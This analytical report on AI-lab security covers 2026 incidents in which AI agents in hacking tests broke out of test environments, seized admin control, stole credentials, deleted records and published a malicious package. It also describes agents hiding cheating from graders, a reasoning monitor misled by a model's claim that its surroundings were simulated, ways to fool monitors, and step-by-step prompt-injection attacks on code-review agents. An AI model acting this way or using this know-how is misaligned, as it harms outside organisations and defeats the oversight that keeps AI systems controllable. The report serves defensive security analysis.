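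In August, Anthropic's monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on computing clusters with very sensitive resources. One employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. The agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of this damage. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief would avoid causing such damage and could go unnoticed, and the sensitive resources on these clusters make a monitoring gap more serious there than elsewhere. Outside testers have also found weaknesses in laboratories' internal monitoring.

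The August report covers events up to mid-July, so some of the gaps may have closed since. On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It also said that, during a security drive that began in April, it had expanded its records of activity on individual machines and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It did not publish new coverage rates.

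### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to find employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, its security team gives the model a news article about the company's internal affairs. The model, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The account comes from The Information, which relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. OpenAI has also advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by combining data from several sources, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The advertisement makes the report more plausible but does not confirm that the tool exists.

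Searching for the source of a known leak is much easier than detecting a theft, because the investigators already know that someone passed on information and roughly what it was. A spy who steals training methods does not publish them, so there is no article to start from. Even when there is an article, the model may only find that 300 people could read the leaked document.

### Tests on simulated employees

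Companies rarely publish logs of real thefts, so researchers often test insider detectors on synthetic data. The best-known dataset comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its designers used software to generate the logins, emails and file use of an imaginary company, and added malicious insiders who follow scripts. In one script, an employee who has never worked late or used removable drives starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.

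A high score on such data is weak evidence that a detector would work in a laboratory. The simulated thief changes behaviour abruptly, whereas Ding uploaded a few files at a time for almost a year. Simulated colleagues also tend to behave more regularly than real ones, who change projects, travel and make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 simulated employees each day but 1 in 100 real ones, a company of 5,000 people would get 50 false alarms a day instead of five. A data set may also include a far larger share of thieves than a real company has, which hides the base-rate problem.

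Language models have a further advantage on public data sets. A model's training data may have included the data set and descriptions of the scripts, so the model can recognise a scenario without working out that the behaviour is suspicious. If another language model wrote the simulated employees' messages, the two models may also have learned similar patterns of how a thief behaves.

Anthropic's invented examples of sabotage have a similar weakness. A laboratory could stage thefts of documents as well as weights by having volunteers remove harmless files slowly, as Ding did.

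### What monitoring costs employees

A model that reads all of a company's messages will also read about illnesses, family troubles and complaints about managers. Someone replying to Shlegeris observed that almost constant surveillance becomes feasible when thinking costs little. They found this terrifying for domestic life but thought it might be useful where the stakes are very high.

A laboratory could reduce the intrusion by having the model release only alerts, so that people never read messages that raise no suspicion. But investigators need the evidence behind an alert, and accused employees need it to defend themselves. Both also need a way to check that the evidence is genuine, since a compromised monitor could produce false evidence.

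Employment law may limit what a laboratory can record. American employers can generally monitor work accounts. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a say over technology that can monitor staff. European data protection law also requires monitoring to be proportionate. A laboratory with offices in several countries may have to monitor less in some of them.

Whistleblowers have particular reason to worry, because a tool that lists who read a leaked document cannot show whether the leaker sold it or reported a danger to the public. Employees who know about the tool may keep quiet, even where the law protects them. The laboratory would then also lose warnings from people, like the tip that exposed Ding.

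The laboratory could exempt messages to regulators, lawyers and an internal safety office from monitoring. Mowshowitz argues against any completely unmonitored zone for AI agents, even where nobody can think of a danger, because an agent may find a use for it. A dishonest employee could also misuse a confidential channel, but for people a narrow exemption seems worth the risk. The laboratory can keep the text private while limiting the size of attachments. This would stop anyone from sending out model weights that way, but not a short description of a training method.

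The central record would be a valuable target. A full log of critical development work could reveal experiments, training methods and which accounts can access sensitive systems. Ding gathered his material over almost a year, but an intruder who could read such a log might find as much with a few searches. The model that analyses the log needs broad access to it, and the model's administrators may have the same access. Deleting old entries would limit the loss but could erase evidence of a slow theft. If Google had kept its laptop logs for only six months, they would no longer have shown Ding's uploads when the tip arrived.

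## What did the 2026 incidents show about laboratories' defences?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. These unplanned break-ins showed how quickly each laboratory noticed an intruder and how it responded, which simulated employees and invented examples cannot show. OpenAI's agents entered both its own research systems and Hugging Face's, so the table below has separate columns for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

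| | OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | 8 May (failed attempt); 26 May (internet access) | 11 July (production systems) | January |
| First alert | 27 June | Time not published | None reported |
| Human recognition | 5 July (break-in to one service); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 13–16 July | Late July; August for the January case |
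| Containment | 5 July, but agents got out again by 8 July; second effort from 19 July | 13–16 July | None; the runs ended without intervention |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 16 July | 30 July; after August for the January case |

### OpenAI's missed warnings

Most of OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It let the test environment reach the internet only through a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks often looked for the answers elsewhere.

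The problems began during training, before July. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to misuse the package service and failed. By 26 May other agents were using the service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but testing and training continued.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of the research network for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found signs that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a more restricted version. Tests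 resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs or did not act on them. On 27 June the software raised an alert, but people misjudged it. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere looked normal. A model triaging the alert might have closed it for the same reason. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages.

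The formula for an insider's chances of success assumed that a laboratory dismisses anyone it catches. Detection lowers an intruder's chance of eventual success only if the laboratory then removes the intruder's access. OpenAI detected misuse twice in nine days, but the tests continued after the first detection and resumed after the second. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the earlier message board was in use, so they may already have learned to look for such routes.

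OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert about the attack on Hugging Face during the attack. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unidentified AI agents had broken in, OpenAI wrote to it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July and concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

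*OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters account published by Republic World, reports that someone had already alerted the FBI by then. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. An agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

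In those five and a half hours, a thief with a 1 Gbit/s connection could have sent out 2.5 TB, enough for two copies of the 1 TB model in the earlier example. With a limit of 1 MB/s, the thief could have sent only 2 per cent of one copy. OpenAI took much longer to clear up. It removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and did not find and shut down the last version of the main research model until 29 July.

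### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Later that day they began running their own code there, and in under 13 hours they expanded their access from one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, some of them on other companies' systems. Two-thirds of these actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

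Hugging Face used a language model to triage its security signals, and the model flagged the break-in by combining several of them, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the system did not raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the staff on call, as the security company Anzenna explains in its commentary on the case. Hugging Face has not published when the alert appeared, so outsiders cannot tell how long this delayed the response. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

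The investigation started too late to prevent the losses. The agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, along with parts of private datasets that contained test answers. The last action in the reconstruction dates from Monday afternoon. That Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier in the week. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

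Even so, Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which had stronger models and the agents' logs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because strange commands stand out more on production servers than in a laboratory's hacking tests. But the outcome fits Tsegai and colleagues' finding that a stronger model adds little to triage. Even the best model would have helped little if its alerts did not reach someone who would act on them.

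### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face also used AI to work out what the agents had done. It wanted models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial providers' frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

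Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and credentials never left the company's systems. Its later forensic account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the investigation with GLM-5.2 and gives a timeline of the attack.

To prepare for this problem, SANS, which trains security professionals, advises other defenders to test a capable open-weight model before an incident, because a process for requesting exceptions can't replace a working tool. Hugging Face gives similar advice, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Approved access to less restricted models would also help if an organisation has it before an attack.

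A laboratory can switch off its own models' safeguards, so the safeguards widen its advantage over both other defenders and attackers who depend on commercial models. But the laboratory may also need those defenders to succeed. For example, OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

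The episode became part of the dispute over open weights. Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to promote open models for security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access might help attackers more where they have a strong advantage over defenders, and called for testing before release, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that one defender needed an open model, but it cannot settle which side gains more because it does not show how many attackers the same model has helped.

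### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and on 30 July reported three incidents, the earliest from April. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

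Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these companies leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

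Nobody at Anthropic intervened in the Mythos 5 run, which ended when its session timed out while the model was preparing another package. PyPI had removed an earlier package within an hour, without access to the model's reasoning or Anthropic's logs. Anthropic did not learn of the attack until long afterwards.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Amodei on 2 September that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic from the tests before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. He also complained that Anthropic had not confirmed whether there were only three incidents, which was a fair concern given that it later disclosed the January case.

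Anthropic says that the failure happened in a third party's test environments and that its own internal security did not contribute. That explains how the models got out, but not why Anthropic took months to find the incidents. It had transcripts of the runs, and it found three incidents within a week of starting to look.

The company largely accepts this point. In its August statement, Anthropic says that the company-wide hardening it began in April had missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but in general it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. If a random sample covers 1 per cent of runs, the chance that it includes at least one of the seven is

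1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.07.

A 10 per cent sample would have a 52 per cent chance of including evidence of the intrusion, which a reviewer would still have to recognise. Anthropic has not published the size of its sample.

### Would the new monitors have caught the agents?

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also widened its monitoring of agents inside the company and now asks outside evaluators to monitor tests continuously.

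When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that the model had done no real harm.

A monitor might do better if it first judged the evidence without seeing the agent's explanation, much like the challenger in Tsegai and colleagues' triage system. In a further experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the reasoning that had led up to it. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so after only 1 per cent of its actions during the incident.

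OpenAI also relies on monitors that read models' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, it had used such monitors mainly on internal coding, not on research tests like ExploitGym, where the agents were learning to attack.

Both companies tested their monitors on attacks they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors will work against the next attack. Anthropic's failure with Mythos 5 is also a reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence in the same method.

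An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own training, where reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

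An hour from action to pause would be a large improvement on OpenAI's record in July, but still too slow to stop a thief with a fast connection and no egress limit.

### From escaped agents to weight thieves

The intruders in these incidents were the laboratories' own models, not states, and neither company reports that an agent stole weights. The models started inside a test environment, with computing power that the laboratory paid for and some or all of the usual safeguards switched off. A foreign intelligence service would have to break in and then get past the special controls around the weights, which these incidents did not test. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate *p*, the chance that a single attempt to steal weights succeeds.

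The agents were easier to catch than a spy would be. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but finding out what it could do. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide cheating from the software that graded them, but the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents also caused an outage, which led OpenAI to discover the first serious break-in. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would avoid overloading a service and might go unnoticed for longer.

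Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees the incident as a failure of security operations rather than evidence of what AI can do. He argues that OpenAI put models trained to exploit flaws into an environment not designed for hostile code, with one networked service that every agent could reach. He is right that this was an old kind of mistake, and the decisions of 27 June and 7 July made it worse. But the agents also found several flaws unknown to the service's maker, and they overcame OpenAI's repairs within two days. Less capable models might have failed to get past the same poor design.

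Both laboratories were already using strong models for security when the incidents happened. Those models did not protect the research tests at OpenAI or the contractors' tests at Anthropic, because neither laboratory adequately monitored them. OpenAI has since used its models to search its research systems for flaws, and later began the security sprint that became the Defense Factory. A thief would look for places that such work has not yet reached, and a laboratory can create such a place whenever it sets up a new kind of test or hires another evaluator.

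## Do AI security tools give attackers a new way in?

A laboratory's security agents are a tempting target because they need much the same access that an intruder wants. To find and fix flaws, they have to read source code, run programs and propose changes. In its Defense Factory, OpenAI manages the agents' secrets centrally and collects the flaws they find in a shared backlog. An intruder who took control of these agents might get in one step what would otherwise take several break-ins.

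Security agents also have to read text that attackers can write. A code reviewer reads changes that outsiders propose. An alert-triage model reads logs, where a username may be anything a visitor typed. Even an agent that works only on private code will usually read comments in open-source libraries. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send information out (Lisichkin, 2026, *My Agentic Trust Issues*). Many security agents have all three properties unless someone removes one.

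### How planted text becomes an action

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them. Suppose a laboratory publishes one of its tools on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and an AI agent reviews every change that outsiders propose. The agent can attach labels such as "needs work" or "security checked".

An outsider proposes to correct a spelling mistake. The description of the change includes a sentence written as if it came from the project's maintainers, asking for the "security checked" label. GitHub automatically starts a temporary machine, which downloads the code and runs the agent. The agent's software then combines the maintainers' real instructions, the changed lines and the outsider's description into one sequence of text for the model. The model's training helps it tell instructions from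 material under review, but not reliably.

If the model treats the planted sentence as an instruction, it generates a request to attach the label. The agent's software checks only that the agent has permission to attach labels, then uses the project's credentials to do it. The label appears under the project's own name, and the outsider needs neither a password nor a flaw in the project's code. This example is harmless because the change only corrects a spelling mistake. The same method could do harm if the change introduced a flaw and a busy maintainer trusted the label, or if the agent could read secret keys and post them in a comment.

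In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed that real agents fail in this way. They put instructions in the title of a proposed code change and got Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review to run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Variants of the attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one of the tools the attack used, while Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. Guan says neither fix removes the cause, because the agents still have broad powers while they read text from strangers.

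### How often prompt injection works

The largest public measurement comes from a contest run by the company Gray Swan AI with several laboratories and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of the 41 simulated tasks, 15 were for coding agents. In each task, participants could plant text in one place, such as a code comment or an email. An attack generally counted as a success only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

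Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. A rate of 0.5 per cent is little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39,

and with 500 attempts it is about 92 per cent. In the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ways to fool the models.

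Real attackers usually know less than the contest participants, who could see the agent's conversation up to the planted text and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. But the participants varied in skill, and an expert would do better than the average. The tests also used models from late 2025, most of them with extended reasoning switched off, so the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra may be quite different. A laboratory's strongest model may not be the hardest to fool, because the contest found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack.

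An attacker can also mislead a reviewer without giving it any instruction. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, proposed changes that undid the repairs of 33 flaws in open-source projects. They tested two automatic reviewers, one based on Claude Code and the other on CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. Stock phrases meant to bias the reviewers did not work and sometimes made them more suspicious. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the change's description after each rejection until the reviewer approved the change. This worked for 32 of the 33 flaws. One successful description contained a bogus mathematical proof that the change could not weaken access controls.

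The researchers tested their attacks on private copies of the projects, and a real attacker could do the same. The attacker could then submit only a version that had already worked, so a low success rate per attempt would not protect the project. Testing in advance is harder against a laboratory's private review system because an outsider has to guess its instructions and rules, though an insider may be able to read them.

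### When one agent can command another

A laboratory may let anyone send text to a weak agent and reserve a powerful one for trusted staff. This separation fails if the weak agent can give orders to the powerful one. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes such a case in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. One agent sorted changes that anyone could propose, and it could only read them, comment and add labels. Another had wider powers and responded only to comments from trusted people. But the first agent posted its comments from an account that Google had given the status of a trusted collaborator, so those comments could trigger the second agent.

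In a copy of this arrangement, Lisichkin planted text that made the first agent post a comment, which started the second agent. The second agent's access token would have let an attacker edit maintainers' comments and add an approval from the project's bot. The attacker could then have faked a convincing record of review for a malicious change. Google made the repository more secure but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change.

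Google soon added two more agents with a similar weakness to the same repository. This time an attacker could have stolen a long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud services. Google removed the affected workflows and confirmed the fix in July. It said an attacker would still have had to get past a further internal review to reach its own codebase. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for such agents, but Google's repairs support his account.

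Lisichkin had found a related problem in April, in an agent that sorted bug reports for Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI. Google's engineers had deliberately withheld a token from the agent, but another step in the process had saved it on the same machine's disk. An attacker could have used the token to start a second workflow and gain the ability to change Gemini CLI itself. Lisichkin tested the whole chain only on a copy, with weaker instructions to the model. He reports that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but followed his text, which did not mention secrets. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the day after his first report and released a fix a week later.

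At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on agents running with default settings in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Anthropic had to repair its agent three times because Meged found a new way through after each patch. After Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run commands, he read secrets with tools that needed no approval and sent the secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, traces the weaknesses to assumptions in the software around the models, so a more resistant model would not remove all the weaknesses.

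OpenAI's agent worked in two stages that shared a folder. An attacker could get the first stage to write instructions into a file, which the second, more powerful stage then trusted. OpenAI separated the stages, but its Defense Factory also relies on shared files, where each stage records its findings for later stages. A laboratory would need to check such notes as carefully as code, because text planted in one scan could influence every later scan.

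All these repositories were public, and none of the researchers reports gaining access to model weights. The cases are good evidence that leading AI companies set up agents with too much power, but they do not show that the companies made the same mistakes in the systems that hold the weights.

### A scanner that stole credentials

Attackers can also tamper with a security tool before the defender runs it, as in the case of Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. Trivy is not an AI model, but its case is relevant because OpenAI advises companies to connect their existing scanners to security agents, and a scanner often runs where it can reach the same secrets as those agents.

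According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a wrong setting in the Trivy project in late February and stole a powerful access token. The project's team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used one of these to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy automatically to point to malicious code. Organisations then began to run the malicious code without having changed anything on their side.

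The malicious code in the companion tool collected cloud credentials and other secrets, then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. The team contained the attack after about three hours, but three days later the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), people who downloaded affected copies from Docker's service between 19 and 23 March may have exposed their credentials.

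The attack on Trivy also involved AI. In late February, two versions of Trivy's code editor extension contained hidden prompts meant to make developers' AI coding tools collect data, according to the security company Aviatrix. The prompts were not in the project's public source code, so an audit of that code would have missed them.

Aqua Security now tells users to specify code by its cryptographic fingerprint, because an attacker can move a version label to different code. The company found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial product, which has separate systems and adopts open-source versions late, after a review. That delay conflicts with the need to install security fixes quickly. A laboratory could run each new version for a few days on a machine without real credentials, and skip the wait only when the version fixes a serious flaw.

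### A list of confirmed flaws

A laboratory that searches its own code builds up a list of flaws it has confirmed but not yet fixed. OpenAI's agents also keep the evidence that reproduces each flaw, which may give an attacker most of what they need to build an exploit. In the earlier example, the defender found 190 of the system's 200 flaws. Suppose 95 of those are still unfixed. An attacker whose model finds one flaw in ten would find nine or ten of the 95 by searching, but could get all 95, with directions for triggering them, by stealing the list.

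A stolen list of unrepaired flaws is mainly useful to an intruder who already has some access, because they can use it to get further. Fast repair limits the damage from such a leak, as well as from ordinary attacks, because the list goes out of date as the laboratory fixes the flaws. If the backlog halves every 1.5 months, only a quarter of the flaws on the list will still be usable after three months.

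A laboratory can store the list of flaws separately from the code, show each repairing agent only the flaw it is working on, and delete working demonstrations once it has checked the fix. The agent that merges duplicate reports is harder to restrict because it has to compare many findings. It may need only the affected files and a short description of each flaw, not the instructions for triggering it.

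### A hacking model already inside

OpenAI used its latest cyber models in its security sprint, and a laboratory can switch off such models' safeguards for its own use. An intruder who takes over a security engineer's account might be able to use the unrestricted models too. The laboratory would then lose its head start over that intruder, even if no weights were stolen. The model would also run next to the private source code, on computers the laboratory pays for.

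AISI's test of its own cloud platform showed that a search from inside can cost little. An intruder using the laboratory's own model might also be hard to notice, because the security team runs the same kind of search with it.

OpenAI monitors agents that run its cyber models, though it does not say how often that monitoring detects misuse. A stronger control would tie each session to a named target and an approved task, with access that expires when the task ends. This would be a small burden in planned audits. In an emergency it could delay investigators, so the laboratory would need a few people who can approve access at any hour.

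### One model in every role

A laboratory may use one model to write code, review it and watch for misuse. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family have similar blind spots, so the reviewer removes few of the writer's mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of flaws, 9 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, but 30 per cent do when they always miss the same ones.

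Measurements suggest that using a different model for a second review helps modestly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2 per cent of their combined findings, and reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. If every review reports the same number of findings, a second review by the same model adds about 31 per cent more, and one by a different model adds 37 to 46 per cent. These figures exclude flaws that every reviewer missed.

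Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer were more likely to make the same errors. The study mostly used multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about code. Still, a laboratory that uses its own best model for every task fits both conditions. An attacker could look for a kind of flaw that the model tends to miss, then expect the reviewer and the monitor to miss it too.

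### What the countermeasures cost

Willison quotes a design rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. This would prevent most of the prompt-injection attacks described here, even when the model fails to recognise them. But it also makes the agent less useful, so a laboratory has to decide which powers the agent can do without.

Read-only access stops an agent from changing code, labels or settings. The agent can still search for flaws almost as quickly, but someone else has to fix them. Read-only access does not stop leaks, as Meged showed when he stole secrets from Anthropic's agent through approved reading tools. A read-only agent therefore also needs to run on a machine that holds no unnecessary secrets and has a tightly restricted connection to the outside.

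OpenAI uses short-lived isolated environments in the Defense Factory, so anything an attacker leaves behind is removed after each run. Setting up these environments takes time, which slows testing. They offer little protection if they contain a valuable key, because an attacker can steal it in seconds. In the attack on Gemini CLI, the planted text would have kept the temporary machine running for five minutes so that the attacker could use the stolen token.

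Separate credentials for each agent would have stopped the weaker agent in Google's repository from passing as a trusted collaborator. They barely slow an agent down, but engineers have to define each agent's permissions and update them when its job changes. Lisichkin also advises companies not to tie agents to human accounts or long-lived tokens.

A second model adds the time and cost of another review, which is small compared with a day of an engineer's work. But the same planted text may fool it too. Some strategies in the Gray Swan contest worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and against several model families. Giving the second reviewer different evidence probably helps more. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9 per cent of risky proposals, compared with 22.9 per cent when they had independent sources. Alexopoulos and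 colleagues found a simple way to do this for code. When they removed the descriptions of the changes, the reviewers caught the flaw in every affected case. But without the descriptions, a reviewer can no longer see what a change is for, which could lead to more false alarms.

Human approval is the slowest of these controls. If one person spent ten minutes checking the repair for each of the 7,245 flaws that Cloudflare passed to its engineers, this would take about 30 working weeks. People can also approve changes too easily, especially when a forged record makes it look as if someone else has already checked. A laboratory can reserve human approval for changes to access rights, live services and the security tools themselves, and ask the approver to look at the change instead of the agent's summary.

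Requiring a person to approve every action beforehand would be a mistake during a theft, which may take only minutes over a fast connection. A model could cut a suspicious connection at once and then ask a person whether to restore it. An attacker might fake signs of theft to interrupt the service, but the laboratory can reverse an interruption, unlike a theft of weights.

### When a tool is worth its risk

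In the earlier example of separate routes to the weights, code auditing cut the yearly chance of theft from 28 to about 21 per cent. Let *q* be the yearly chance that an attacker gets the weights through the auditing tool itself. If this route is independent of the others, the total chance of theft is

1 − (1 − 0.208)(1 − *q*),

which stays below 28 per cent as long as *q* is less than about 9 per cent. A read-only auditor with no valuable keys and no open connection to the outside should be well below that.

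The same comparison applies to each extra permission. Letting the auditor install its own repairs might save a day or two per flaw, which is little compared with a head start of several months. But it would also give anyone who fooled the auditor a direct way to change live systems. For most repairs, the laboratory would do better to keep a person between the auditor and its live systems.

Whether to use AI for alert triage is harder to decide, because intruders can write some of the text in the logs and benefit if the model dismisses an alert. But staff cannot read 10,000 false alarms a day without help. A laboratory could let the model close routine alerts but still send every alert about the weights to a person, whatever the model concludes.

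The hardest agent to justify is one that reads messages from the public and also has keys to other systems. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, saves a maintainer a few minutes on each one and doesn't need the keys to do it.

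## What is left of the advantage if the weights are stolen?

None of these defences can guarantee that nobody will copy a frontier model's weights. By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although RAND had counted at least one leak. Any estimate of the damage therefore has to start from what a thief could do with the weights.

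### What a thief gains and lacks

Whoever steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any hacking skill that the laboratory withholds from customers. As with an open-weight model, the thief can remove the safeguards, and the laboratory cannot monitor or recall the copy.

A private copy also lets the thief study a model that the laboratory may be using to review code and triage alerts. Suppose that a monitor built on this model would flag 90 per cent of the disguises an intruder might try. An intruder who has to guess gets past it 10 per cent of the time. One who can first test 20 independent disguises on a private copy finds at least one that works with probability

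1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88,

and the failed tests raise no alarm. The real gain would be smaller, because the laboratory's monitor has its own instructions and can search internal records that the thief's copy cannot.

The stolen model is less useful for finding new flaws in the laboratory's code. Copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so if the laboratory has already searched its code with that model, the thief will mostly find flaws the laboratory knows about, and can exploit them only until the laboratory repairs them.

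The thief needs chips to run the model. Holding 1 TB of weights takes about 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, which a state or a rich criminal group can obtain. Running the model for millions of users is much harder. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. His figures concern training, but the same shortage would limit how many copies of a stolen model a Chinese company could run.

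*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights may be worth less than they seem because of the cost of running the model. If developers improve models mainly by spending more computing power on each answer, a thief who wants to use the model as widely as its owner does will pay far more to run it than the owner paid to train it. The argument is sound for a commercial rival, but someone attacking a single laboratory needs to run the model far less. At RAND's 2024 price of half a US cent per thousand tokens, 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each would cost $50,000, and a state could afford many times that.

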